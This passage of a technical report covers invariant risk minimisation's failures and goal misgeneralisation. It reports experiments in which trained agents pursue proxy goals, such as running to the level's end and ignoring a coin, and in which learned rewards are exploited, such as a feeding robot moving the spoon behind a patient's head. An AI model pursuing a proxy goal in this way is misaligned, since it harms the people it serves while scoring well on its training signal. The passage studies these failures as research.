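The penalty misses the problem because it only measures whether multiplying all the outputs by the same number would reduce the error. When the output is 0.29, the average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second, so the output is too low. When the output is 0.96, it is slightly too high, but this happens more often, so the two errors cancel. The exact constraint applies to each output value separately, so this predictor violates it.

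Adding environments does not help here, because the predictor has zero penalty for every value of $\beta$. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 still selects this predictor however many environments are added, as long as colour does not match the label less than 28% of the time in each one.

The example is less damaging than the losses suggest. All three predictors have the same sign as shape, so they are all 90% accurate at test, and a benchmark that reports only accuracy would show no difference between them. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding images, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when the network received the digit and its colour separately.

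### What the penalty holds constant

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, explain this failure by the indirect way in which IRM achieves invariance. For squared error, the exact constraint requires the average label among examples with output $o$ to equal $o$ in every environment. The average labels then match across environments because they all equal the same number. IRMv1 keeps only a weaker condition,

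$$\mathbb{E}_e[oY] = \mathbb{E}_e[o^2],$$

and both sides of this equation can change between environments. For the misleading predictor above, both are 0.70 in the first training environment, 0.67 in the second and 0.24 at test. The penalty is zero throughout, although it holds nothing constant.

Their alternative, MRI-v1, requires $\mathbb{E}_e[oY]$ to be the same in every training environment. In the two-bit example, this quantity is $(0.9 - \beta)a + (\beta - 0.1)b$, which stays the same only if $a = b$, so MRI-v1 removes colour. For linear models, Huh and Baidya proved that it removes all spurious features if there are more training environments than spurious features and certain coincidences do not occur among the environments.

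MRI-v1 makes a stronger assumption than IRM, because it requires the labels to have the same distribution in every environment. In this report's first regression example, where the spread of the cause $X_1$ differed between environments, $\mathbb{E}[X_1 Y]$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so MRI-v1 would reject the true cause. It also cannot rule out a spurious feature whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. If colour were wrong 20% of the time in both training environments, every choice of $a$ and $b$ would pass.

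### Penalties that shrink a feature without removing it

A model may still use a varying spurious feature because the penalty is too weak. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, study this using Landau theory, which physicists developed to describe phase transitions such as the loss of magnetism in a heated magnet. In their simplest model, a feature's weight is the product of two trained parameters. At the end of training, its size is

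$$|\beta^*| = \frac{\max\left(|a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)},\ 0\right)}{m + \lambda_4\gamma}.$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the feature's relation to the label, $\gamma$ is how sensitive the feature is to the environment, $\mu$ is the strength of the usual penalty on large parameters, and $m$ is the curvature of the training loss. $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ are the strengths of two kinds of invariance penalty. The first can reduce the weight to exactly zero at a finite strength, while the second only shrinks it.

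IRM behaves mainly like the second kind, though its effect becomes erratic at large strengths. Suppose $a = 0.8$, $\mu = 0.1$, $m = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0$. A feature with $\gamma = 0.2$ has a weight of 0.23 when $\lambda_4$ is 10, and 0.03 when it is 100. A feature with $\gamma = 0$ has a weight of 0.7 at every value of $\lambda_4$.

In this model, both penalties depend on $\gamma$, so neither affects a feature that is insensitive to the environment. The formula is exact only for the simple model, but Wang and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in small neural networks, including gradual shrinkage under penalties of the second kind. If a model trained with IRM still depends slightly on a spurious feature, the feature may have varied across the training environments, and the penalty may have reduced its weight without removing it entirely.

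### Large margins and memorised exceptions

Trained classifiers can also rely on a spurious feature even when the invariant feature alone is enough, as Nagarajan and colleagues found for maximum-margin classifiers on coloured digits.

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 training images and colour is misleading in 10 of them. Shape always indicates the correct label, but its signal has size 0.1, while colour's has size 1. Each image also has a unique detail of size 1, such as an odd pen stroke, which a classifier can use to memorise that image. The largest-margin classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every image a score of at least 1 in favour of its label.

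A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 10, so the sum of its squared weights is 100. For the largest-margin classifier, the sum is about 29. It gives shape a weight of 2.9 and colour a weight of 0.7, and memorises the ten exceptions from their unique details. On a new image with misleading colour, shape adds 0.29 to the score for the correct label and colour subtracts 0.70, so the classifier predicts the wrong label.

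Even if colour is more reliable in one environment than in another, IRMv1 may do little to stop a classifier from relying on it, because the penalty is close to zero for any classifier that gets every training image confidently right. More data would help, because the exceptions to the colour pattern become harder to memorise as their number grows.

### Limited data, unstable training and tuning

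Even without memorisation, a limited sample makes exact invariance hard to find. Kamath and colleagues studied three environments in which shape is wrong 25% of the time and colour is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. With unlimited data, IRM finds the predictor that uses only shape. To imitate the random variation in a finite sample, they changed the rates by at most half a percentage point. Only the predictor that always outputs zero then had exactly zero penalty in all three environments. A moderate penalty can allow such small differences, but a very strong one removes the useful feature as well.

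Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect. Invariance penalties began to damage the stable feature at lower strengths with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192.

IRM is also hard to optimise. A penalty enforces a constraint exactly only as its strength grows without limit, and Huh and Baidya point out that this makes training slow and unstable. They used an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a term that builds up for as long as the model violates the constraint, so the penalty can stay moderate. This does not remove IRMv1's misleading solutions, because they satisfy its constraint exactly.

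The choice of settings alone can decide the outcome. The first and last rows of the DomainBed table draw on the same set of trained IRM models, so the 18-point difference on Coloured MNIST comes entirely from the data Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used to choose among them. Leaving out one training environment at a time does not solve the problem, because Coloured MNIST has only two and IRM would have just one left, with nothing to compare it to.

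Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings. But better validation data may not be enough. *WILDS* chose settings using environments in neither the training set nor the test set, and IRM still lost to ERM on most datasets.

### Separating the causes

We can diagnose a particular failure by asking whether IRM's exact constraint would exclude the learned predictor if there were unlimited data from the training environments. If it would not, the training environments lack the information needed to reject the predictor. Otherwise, the cause is the penalty, the amount of data or the training procedure.

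We can partly test whether a given model fails because of IRMv1 or because of the training environments. We group new examples from the training environments by the model's output, then compare the average label for each output across environments. In Kamath and colleagues' example, an output of 0.29 goes with an average label of 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other, so the exact constraint excludes the predictor and the failure is due to IRMv1. If the averages match the outputs in every training environment and the model still fails at test time, the environments are the likely cause.

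The comparison needs a lot of data. If a colour predicts the label correctly 89% of the time in one environment and 91% in another, it takes about 1,800 examples of that colour from each environment for the difference to reach two standard errors. The main DomainBed and WILDS results report accuracy and similar scores, which are not enough to answer the question.

| Failure | Does the exact constraint exclude the predictor? | Cause |
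|---|---|---|
| Colour is equally reliable in all training environments | No | Environments |
| A combination of varying features is equally reliable in all of them | No | Environments |
| The misleading two-bit predictor has zero IRMv1 penalty | Yes | Penalty |
| The classifier uses colour and memorises the exceptions | Yes | Limited data and training |

When the invariant features are fully informative, the IRM constraint can allow a small weight on a spurious feature even if that feature varies across the training environments. The environments are still the cause of this failure, but they lack extreme values of the feature rather than variation in its correlation with the label.

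Kamath and colleagues also constructed a case that the question misclassifies. Two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each have the same relation to the label in all environments, but a predictor that uses both is not invariant. IRM therefore selects the feature with the lower training loss. The loss with $X_1$ is 0.47 in every environment. The loss with $X_2$ is $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between environments from about −0.17 to 0.33. If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects $X_2$, whose loss can rise to almost 0.50 at test. The constraint correctly allows both predictors, and the error comes from choosing between them by training loss.

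Asking whether the spurious feature varies across the training environments is also useful only for a constraint on prediction. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied a method that looks for compact, well-separated representations of each class. They added an IRM-style requirement that the same coding rule be optimal in every training environment. A representation that used only a background feature met this requirement, even though the feature's reliability varied between environments. IRM's own constraint would have rejected that representation, so the new constraint caused the failure.

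The environments and the method can also both contribute to a failure. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) reports that IRM's test accuracy on Coloured MNIST rose from 66.8% to 72.2% when the colour flip rates in training changed from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8. The exact constraint excludes colour in both cases, but the larger difference between the flip rates makes it easier for IRMv1 to exclude it with limited data and imperfect training.

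## Experiments with agents whose training never separates the goal from a proxy

Several groups have trained agents in games where, as in the corridor example, a proxy earns the same reward as the intended goal in every training level, and then moved the goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has lost its skills, which is a different failure.

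To make this distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent pursues some goal and one in which it follows a fixed rule that reacts to the square in front of it. They tested this on artificial paths in a grid world. The probability that the path came from a goal-directed agent was 99.99% for a path to the place where the goal used to be, and 7% for the path of an agent that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random.

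### CoinRun

In CoinRun's randomly generated levels, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, is the only source of points, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

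An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Their trained agents missed it a little less often, so they may have responded to the coin slightly.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, trained on about 100 million levels. Their agents also ran to the end, and scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. A thousand times as many levels did not help, because the coin was in the same place in all of them.

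When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, or about 2,000 levels, agents missed it much less often at test. A commenter on an earlier account of the work, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), put the fall at about two thirds and noticed that the agents also died or got stuck more often.

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end. Agents learned to collect the coin wherever it was at test when it was 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the training levels, with equal probability. Shah and colleagues describe this as mild diversity. The distances were small, but the coin was away from the end in about two thirds of the training levels.

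### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other tasks:

| Task | Constant in training | Test | Behaviour at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | The goal was yellow and a line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
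| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

The maze with a line differs from the others because nothing in the training data makes "line" a better description of the goal than "yellow". Going to the gem is a mistake only if the designer intended the agent to seek lines.

In the keys-and-chests task, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the number of keys the agent collected determined how many rewards it could get. At test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them.

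In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged this region in successive experiments. Agents kept using location as a guide, even though it was an imperfect proxy, until the region was quite large. This may be because an agent can head for the corner first and look for the cheese once it is close, which adds little time when the region is small.

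### How many distinguishing levels are enough?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that if returns range from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing levels, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most $\alpha$ in average return. If training stops at any policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, it can therefore stop at this policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

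They then trained agents in three grid-world mazes, with shares of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. In one maze the cheese was usually in the corner, and another was a version of keys and chests. In both, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third maze, the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to go to the dish. There, 1% was enough. (Training that seeks out levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best return needed fewer.)

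These thresholds vary too much between tasks to give a general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say 2% is enough to prevent the failure in CoinRun, but that claim is slightly too strong if a third of the failures remained.

### Other things that stay the same in training

The constant feature can be something other than a location. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept prioritising shields over apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem, because they had experienced a world without monsters.

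Another example used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$, in which the model first asks the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when there were none it still asked a question, such as what the value of 6 was. The ten examples fit the rule "ask for whatever is unknown" and the rule "ask at least one question" equally well.

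Shah and colleagues designed most of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples give little idea of how common it is. One exception involved an existing agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow this partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its own rewards.

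### Causal confusion in imitation learning

*Causal confusion* means that a learner relies on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it, such as the brake light in the earlier driving example. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan and colleagues studied this problem under controlled conditions by training pairs of imitators on the same demonstrations. Only one imitator in each pair saw the expert's previous action, for instance as a small number in the corner of a video game's screen.

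The tasks were driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a simulated robot hop, and three Atari games. All the imitators predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. When they performed the tasks themselves, those with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or failed completely. In Pong, the imitator with the extra information had the lower validation loss but the lower score.

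De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier experiment on driving in a realistic video game, where one of two imitators saw the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

More data of the same kind would not have exposed this error during validation, because the expert's past and present actions are related in the same way in the held-out demonstrations. However, the previous action is an imperfect proxy, so the demonstrations contain some evidence against relying on it, which may be why more demonstrations helped in some tasks.

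De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to test different sets of variables through interaction, and in the car and hopping tasks they found the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of episodes.

The cue can also be a perfect proxy. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot can locate the cup by looking at the bowl, and will grasp the cup successfully in every training example.

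### Causal confusion in learned rewards

In CoinRun, the agent received the correct reward throughout training. In *preference-based reward learning*, the reward itself has to be learned. People compare pairs of an agent's attempts at a task, and a model learns a reward function $r$ that predicts their choices:

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the total rewards of the two attempts. An agent then learns to maximise $r$.

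Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They generated the preferences from a known true reward so they could check the results against it. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Agent's success with the learned reward | Agent's success with the true reward |
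|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, these agents scored higher under the reward model than the agents trained on the true reward did, so they had not simply failed to optimise the learned reward.

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in almost all the attempts in the training data. The reward model learned to use the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. The two measures agree in front of the face, but the reward from the signed difference keeps increasing as the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot learned to move the spoon behind the patient's head.

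In the reaching task, the arm's joint speeds were slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the model gave them a small positive weight. The agent then spun the arm far faster than in any training example, so joint speed dominated the predicted reward despite its small weight. Ahuja and colleagues' theory describes the same danger for classifiers that put a small weight on a spurious feature that later takes extreme values.

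Removing the variables that had no effect on the true reward greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, where the misleading quantity was the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The true reward depends on this position, so a method that only selects variables would have to keep it.

Tien and colleagues also found that validation accuracy was a poor guide to the resulting behaviour. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. Hiding the food particles from the reward model in the feeding task cut the agent's success rate from 97% to 4%, although an agent trained on the true reward did well without seeing them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure *reward confusion* and compares it to a CoinRun agent confusing "run to the right" with "get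 the coin".

### What this implies for invariant risk minimisation

None of these experiments used IRM, and there appears to be no published test of an invariance penalty on CoinRun or a similar task with a perfect proxy. Langosco and colleagues mention that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments "might help", but did not try it. Conclusions about IRM therefore have to come from the theory.

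The closest experiments apply an invariance penalty to rewards learned from demonstrations. Ovinnikov and Buhmann penalised the discriminator in adversarial imitation learning, with mixed results. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) reports that a similar penalty helped policies perform better in changed conditions, though the best penalty strength depended heavily on the data. Both methods rely on differences between demonstrations, so the experiments don't test what happens when the misleading cue never varies.

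CoinRun's levels differ in layout, obstacles and scenery, but if the coin is always at the end, 100,000 levels give no more information about the coin's position than one environment does. Sonar and colleagues count each level as a training environment and cite CoinRun as evidence that good generalisation can require an extremely large number of them. That may be right for learning to jump over obstacles, since the obstacles differ between levels.

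In Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model, an extra environment helps only if the spurious features behave differently in it. A designer could therefore collect more environments than there are spurious features and still fail to exclude the proxy. Grouping CoinRun levels by scenery or difficulty would not separate the goal from the proxy, because running right earns the full reward in every group.

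An invariance penalty might be more useful if a few training levels separate the goal from the proxy but are too rare for ordinary training to make use of them. Suppose the coin is displaced in 100 of 100,000 levels. If every environment contains the same share of these levels, IRM has no basis for rejecting the proxy, as in the corridor example. If these levels are grouped into a separate environment, running right works there only by accident, and IRM could reject the proxy.

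This requires someone to pick out the 100 levels, which is difficult without already suspecting the proxy. IRM also gives each environment equal weight, so with two environments those 100 levels would count for half of the objective. Displacing the coin in only 2% of levels helped ordinary training a great deal, so the extra weight might be enough to teach the agent to collect the coin even without the IRM penalty.

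### Which of the tied goals does an agent learn?

If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, which one an agent learns must depend on the network, the learning algorithm, the order of training or chance. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. Later experiments looked at how visible the competing features are.

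jbkjr and Langosco proposed that the CoinRun agent learns to go right rather than to seek the coin because "go right" is a simple rule for choosing actions. An experiment with a permeable end wall fits this idea. The agent reached the wall 114 times and each time went through and kept moving right, so it had not learned to go to the wall where the coin used to be.

The cheese maze fits less well. A commenter on the 2021 account pointed out that reaching the top right corner of a maze is much more complex than always moving right. The agent still has to navigate the maze, but it doesn't have to locate the cheese.

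Which proxy is simplest may also depend on which part of the agent is learning. The algorithm trains an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun the two share most of their network and learn from the same levels, but they learned different proxies. The critic's estimates were highest next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible, while the actor went straight past the wall. The simplicity of a goal in itself is therefore not enough to predict what each part will learn. None of these experiments varied the simplicity of a proxy while keeping everything else the same.

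Langosco and colleagues suggest that one reason for the agent's behaviour in keys and chests is that picking up keys is a less sparse goal than opening chests, so it gives more frequent feedback. The evidence for this is weak. In training there were more chests than keys and each key opened one chest, so an agent that used all its keys picked up keys as often as it opened chests. It did have to pick up a key before opening a chest, which may have made keys easier to learn about. In CoinRun, the agent reaches the coin and the end of the level at the same moment, so frequency can only matter if each step to the right counts as progress towards the proxy.

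Visibility has the most direct evidence, but only for competing visual features. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why agents trained to find a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They noticed that shrinking the image before the agent saw it made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. However, most agents still preferred the gem in a simplified maze where both objects were always visible.

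The main cause seems to have been how computers encode colour. Images have separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem. The apparent preference for colour over shape was partly an arbitrary choice of channel. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines explained 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

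Agents whose training differed only in the random seed made different choices. The seed affected the network's initial weights and the training levels. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, just one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. By contrast, Langosco and colleagues report that behaviour was consistent across seeds in their experiments, so chance probably matters more in some setups than in others.

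Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually influenced agents' choices more than colour did. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in a maze, most of them on one object and then on another, and let them choose between unfamiliar pairs of objects. Crosses had the strongest influence on what the agents pursued later, and the colour black had the weakest. These results differ from those of the yellow-line experiments, which suggests that agents have no general preference for colour or shape and that their preference depends on the particular objects and images.

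The order of training also mattered. Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned much less about the second goal's new features. For example, an agent that already goes to crosses has little need to learn about colour when its next goal is a cross of a different colour.

Something similar could happen within a single training run in CoinRun. Moving right is useful from the start, and once an agent reliably reaches the end of the level, it collects every coin without having to recognise one. Training then has little error left to correct. This would explain why a proxy that is easier to learn can prevent an agent from learning the intended goal even though both earn the same reward, but the CoinRun experiments did not track which goal the agent learned first.

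## What further information removes the spurious feature

If two processes produce the same training data, a learning algorithm returns the same predictor for both, whatever its objective. Removing a spurious feature that never varies in training therefore requires more information or an assumption. Researchers have tried additions ranging from the date of each example to an expert who takes over from the agent.

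### A recorded variable

When a dataset has no environment labels, some methods infer environments from the inputs and labels alone. Lin and colleagues proved that this cannot work in general. For any process that generates the inputs and labels, they construct another that generates the same distribution but has different invariant features, including some that are spurious in the first. This is possible because processes that generate the variables in different orders can produce the same distribution.

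Their digit experiments tested environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which trains an ordinary model and then uses it to divide the data into environments. This works if the ordinary model relies on the spurious feature. EIIL reached 67.2% test accuracy when shape was the invariant feature, but only 17.8% when colour was. In the second case, the ordinary model relied on colour, so EIIL discarded the invariant feature.

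The method that Lin and colleagues propose, ZIN, needs a variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. It learns a rule $\rho$ that uses $Z$ to divide the data into $K$ environments, and solves

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[R_{\rho_k}(w\circ\Phi) - R_{\rho_k}(w_k\circ\Phi)\right].$$

$R$ is the error on the pooled data and $R_{\rho_k}$ is the part of it from environment $k$. The bracket measures how much a classifier $w_k$ fitted to that environment alone would improve on the shared classifier $w$. The rule $\rho$ is trained to divide the data so that this improvement is as large as possible, while the representation $\Phi$ is trained to keep it small.

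Suppose colour matches the label in 90% of images in each of two countries. If the countries are the environments, IRM keeps colour. But if colour matches the label in 99% of the earlier images and 81% of the later ones, the date can be used to identify colour as spurious. Knowing the period as well as the colour reduces the uncertainty about the label from 0.47 bits to 0.39 bits. If colour were 90% reliable on every date, the uncertainty would stay at 0.47 bits and ZIN would keep colour too.

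Lin and colleagues' guarantee has two main conditions, which they also proved to be necessary:

- $Z$ must add no information about the label once the invariant features are known.
- For every spurious feature, some division of the data based on $Z$ must change the feature's relation to the label.

The first condition rules out any $Z$ that is a direct cause or effect of the label. In the extreme case, where $Z$ is the label itself, dividing the data by $Z$ makes every feature look unstable, including the invariant ones. Lin and colleagues classified land cover from satellite data, training on other continents and testing on Africa. ERM reached 58.3% accuracy, while ZIN reached 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate, which is a milder violation because it carries some information about land cover.

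The proof also assumes that adding another feature cannot reduce the penalty on a spurious feature to zero. This assumption excludes tasks with fully informative invariant features, because adding those features does reduce it to zero.

In a synthetic test, an invariant feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and a spurious feature did so 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period covered. The table shows how the lowest accuracy across four test environments varies with the spurious feature's reliability in the second half.

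| Reliability in the second half | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM with the true division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| 80% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% | 76.5% |

ZIN performed almost as well as IRM without being given the time at which the spurious feature's reliability changed, but both methods did worse as the change became smaller. If the feature had been 99.9% reliable throughout, time would have been useless as the auxiliary variable $Z$.

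The choice of $Z$ mattered just as much on photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise smiles and gender was the spurious feature. With a single annotation as $Z$, such as whether the person looked young, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven annotations it was 67.3%, and IRM with access to gender itself reached 75.0%. So users of ZIN don't have to name the spurious feature, but they do need recorded variables that happen to reveal it. Nobody can fully check the first condition from the data, because that requires already knowing the invariant features.

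### Labels on altered examples

Deng and Jia add labels for inputs that do not occur in the training data. Their algorithm, counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck (CSIB), works as follows for a linear predictor:

1. Use the information bottleneck to find the lowest-entropy representation that keeps the training error below a threshold.
2. Separate the directions in the input that this representation uses from those it ignores.
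3. Make two copies of one training example. Set the used directions to a large negative value in one copy and a large positive value in the other, and leave the ignored directions unchanged.
4. Ask a person to label both copies. If the labels are the same, remove the used directions from the data and return to the first step. If they differ, keep the predictor.

In the earlier counterexample where the invariant feature has six possible values, the bottleneck selects the spurious feature. Setting that feature to −100 or 100 does not change the label of an example whose invariant feature is 3, so the person labels both copies 1 and the algorithm drops the spurious feature. Only the invariant feature remains in the second round. Setting it to −100 and 100 produces the labels 0 and 1, and the algorithm stops after four answers.

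These answers are enough to separate the two features even though both predicted every training label correctly. Deng and Jia proved that the method works for all three of the ways they consider in which spurious features can arise, and that it can work with a single environment. (If the invariant feature depends on the spurious one, the proof also needs the spurious features to separate the two labels perfectly in training.)

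The check in the fourth step can fail to reject a representation that mixes invariant and spurious features. Changing such a representation will usually change the label, so the algorithm keeps it. The proof relies on the bottleneck to exclude these mixtures, but the practical version minimises variance instead of entropy and may not exclude them.

Deng and Jia's synthetic problems directly test the constant case, because the spurious features predict the label perfectly in every training environment. The table gives average test errors with one training environment. In the rotated versions, every input mixes invariant and spurious features.

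| Problem | ERM | IRM | IB-IRM | CSIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels | 50% | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| The same, rotated | 50% | 50% | 30% | 46% |
| Invariant feature depends on the spurious one | 40% | 50% | 46% | 0% |
| The same, rotated | 50% | 31% | 45% | 10% |
| Spurious feature depends on the label | 16% | 18% | 40% | 11% |
| The same, rotated | 17% | 9% | 50% | 21% |

CSIB was best in four of the six rows. A wider search for settings reduced its error on the rotated cows and camels from 46% to 8%, so poor optimisation probably caused much of the original error. Deng and Jia chose the settings for all the methods using 20 test examples, so every method had some information from the test data.

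The result on Coloured MNIST is harder to interpret. CSIB reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 20.4% for IRM, 43.8% for IB-IRM and 9.9% for ERM. But the experiment used the usual colour flip rates, at which IRM had scored higher than CSIB, with 66.9% in the original IRM paper and 66.4% in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Different networks or tuning may explain IRM's lower score here. Colour also varied between the training environments, so this experiment does not show how well altered examples work when colour is constant.

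The theory covers only linear predictors, and Deng and Jia say the method may fail on non-linear problems. The method is also difficult to apply to images, because setting some of an image's linear components to extreme values may make it impossible for a person to recognise and label. Altering only the background of a photograph would avoid this, but requires a way to separate the background from the animal.

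### New situations for agents

A designer who already suspects a proxy can add levels that separate it from the goal, as Shah and colleagues did by varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level. *Minimax-regret* training aims to find such levels when the proxy is unknown. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible return there minus the agent's own return. An adversary within the training system searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them.

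If the coin is away from the end in only 0.1% of levels, ordinary training does little to correct an agent that always runs right. But the agent's regret is 1 in a level where it misses the coin completely, so an adversary that selects such levels maximises the regret from this mistake.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a policy's highest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for every mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole level and the adversary can find the levels with the highest regret.

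In practice the adversary has to search for them. The simpler of the two methods tested stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the maze with cheese in the corner, both prevented the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret succeeded in all three mazes at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

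Calculating regret exactly requires a program that can solve each maze. The alternative was to estimate the best possible return from the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. This worked badly in keys and chests, where chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels and an agent rarely does well there by chance. The adversary therefore underestimated the regret in those levels, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

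If there are no distinguishing levels, replay cannot find any, but ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. The new information then comes from the simulator, which supplies the correct reward in the edited level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that someone can train the agent in distinguishing levels and reward it correctly there, but a learned reward model might fail in exactly those levels.

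#### Reweighting a fixed dataset

Agents that learn from recorded data cannot visit new levels. Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) studied whether such agents do better if they train more often on informative records (*Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*). In one version, they trained several networks to estimate the value of each action and prioritised records on which the networks disagreed. In another, they prioritised records with large prediction errors.

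One dataset came from a maze, with 6,000 episodes in which the goal was in the top right corner and 200 in which it was placed at random. Active sampling matched uniform sampling's best result in half as many training steps, but both reached a similar final score. In a simple traffic game, a flashing tile indicated the right action in 98% of the data. The tile made learning the task four times slower under uniform sampling, and active sampling removed most of this delay.

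The gain was larger in Enduro, a racing game in which the researchers displayed the previous action on the screen. Active sampling raised the highest score by about 40%, and did better with 70% of the data than uniform sampling did with all of it. But Enduro was not typical, since only a few of the 20 Atari games that Gupta and colleagues tried showed this kind of confusion.

Active sampling adds no information, so it works only if the data already contain exceptions to the spurious correlation. Without the 200 random episodes in the maze, every record would fit "go to the corner" as well as "go to the goal", and no choice of sampling weights could distinguish the two.

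#### Training on altered states

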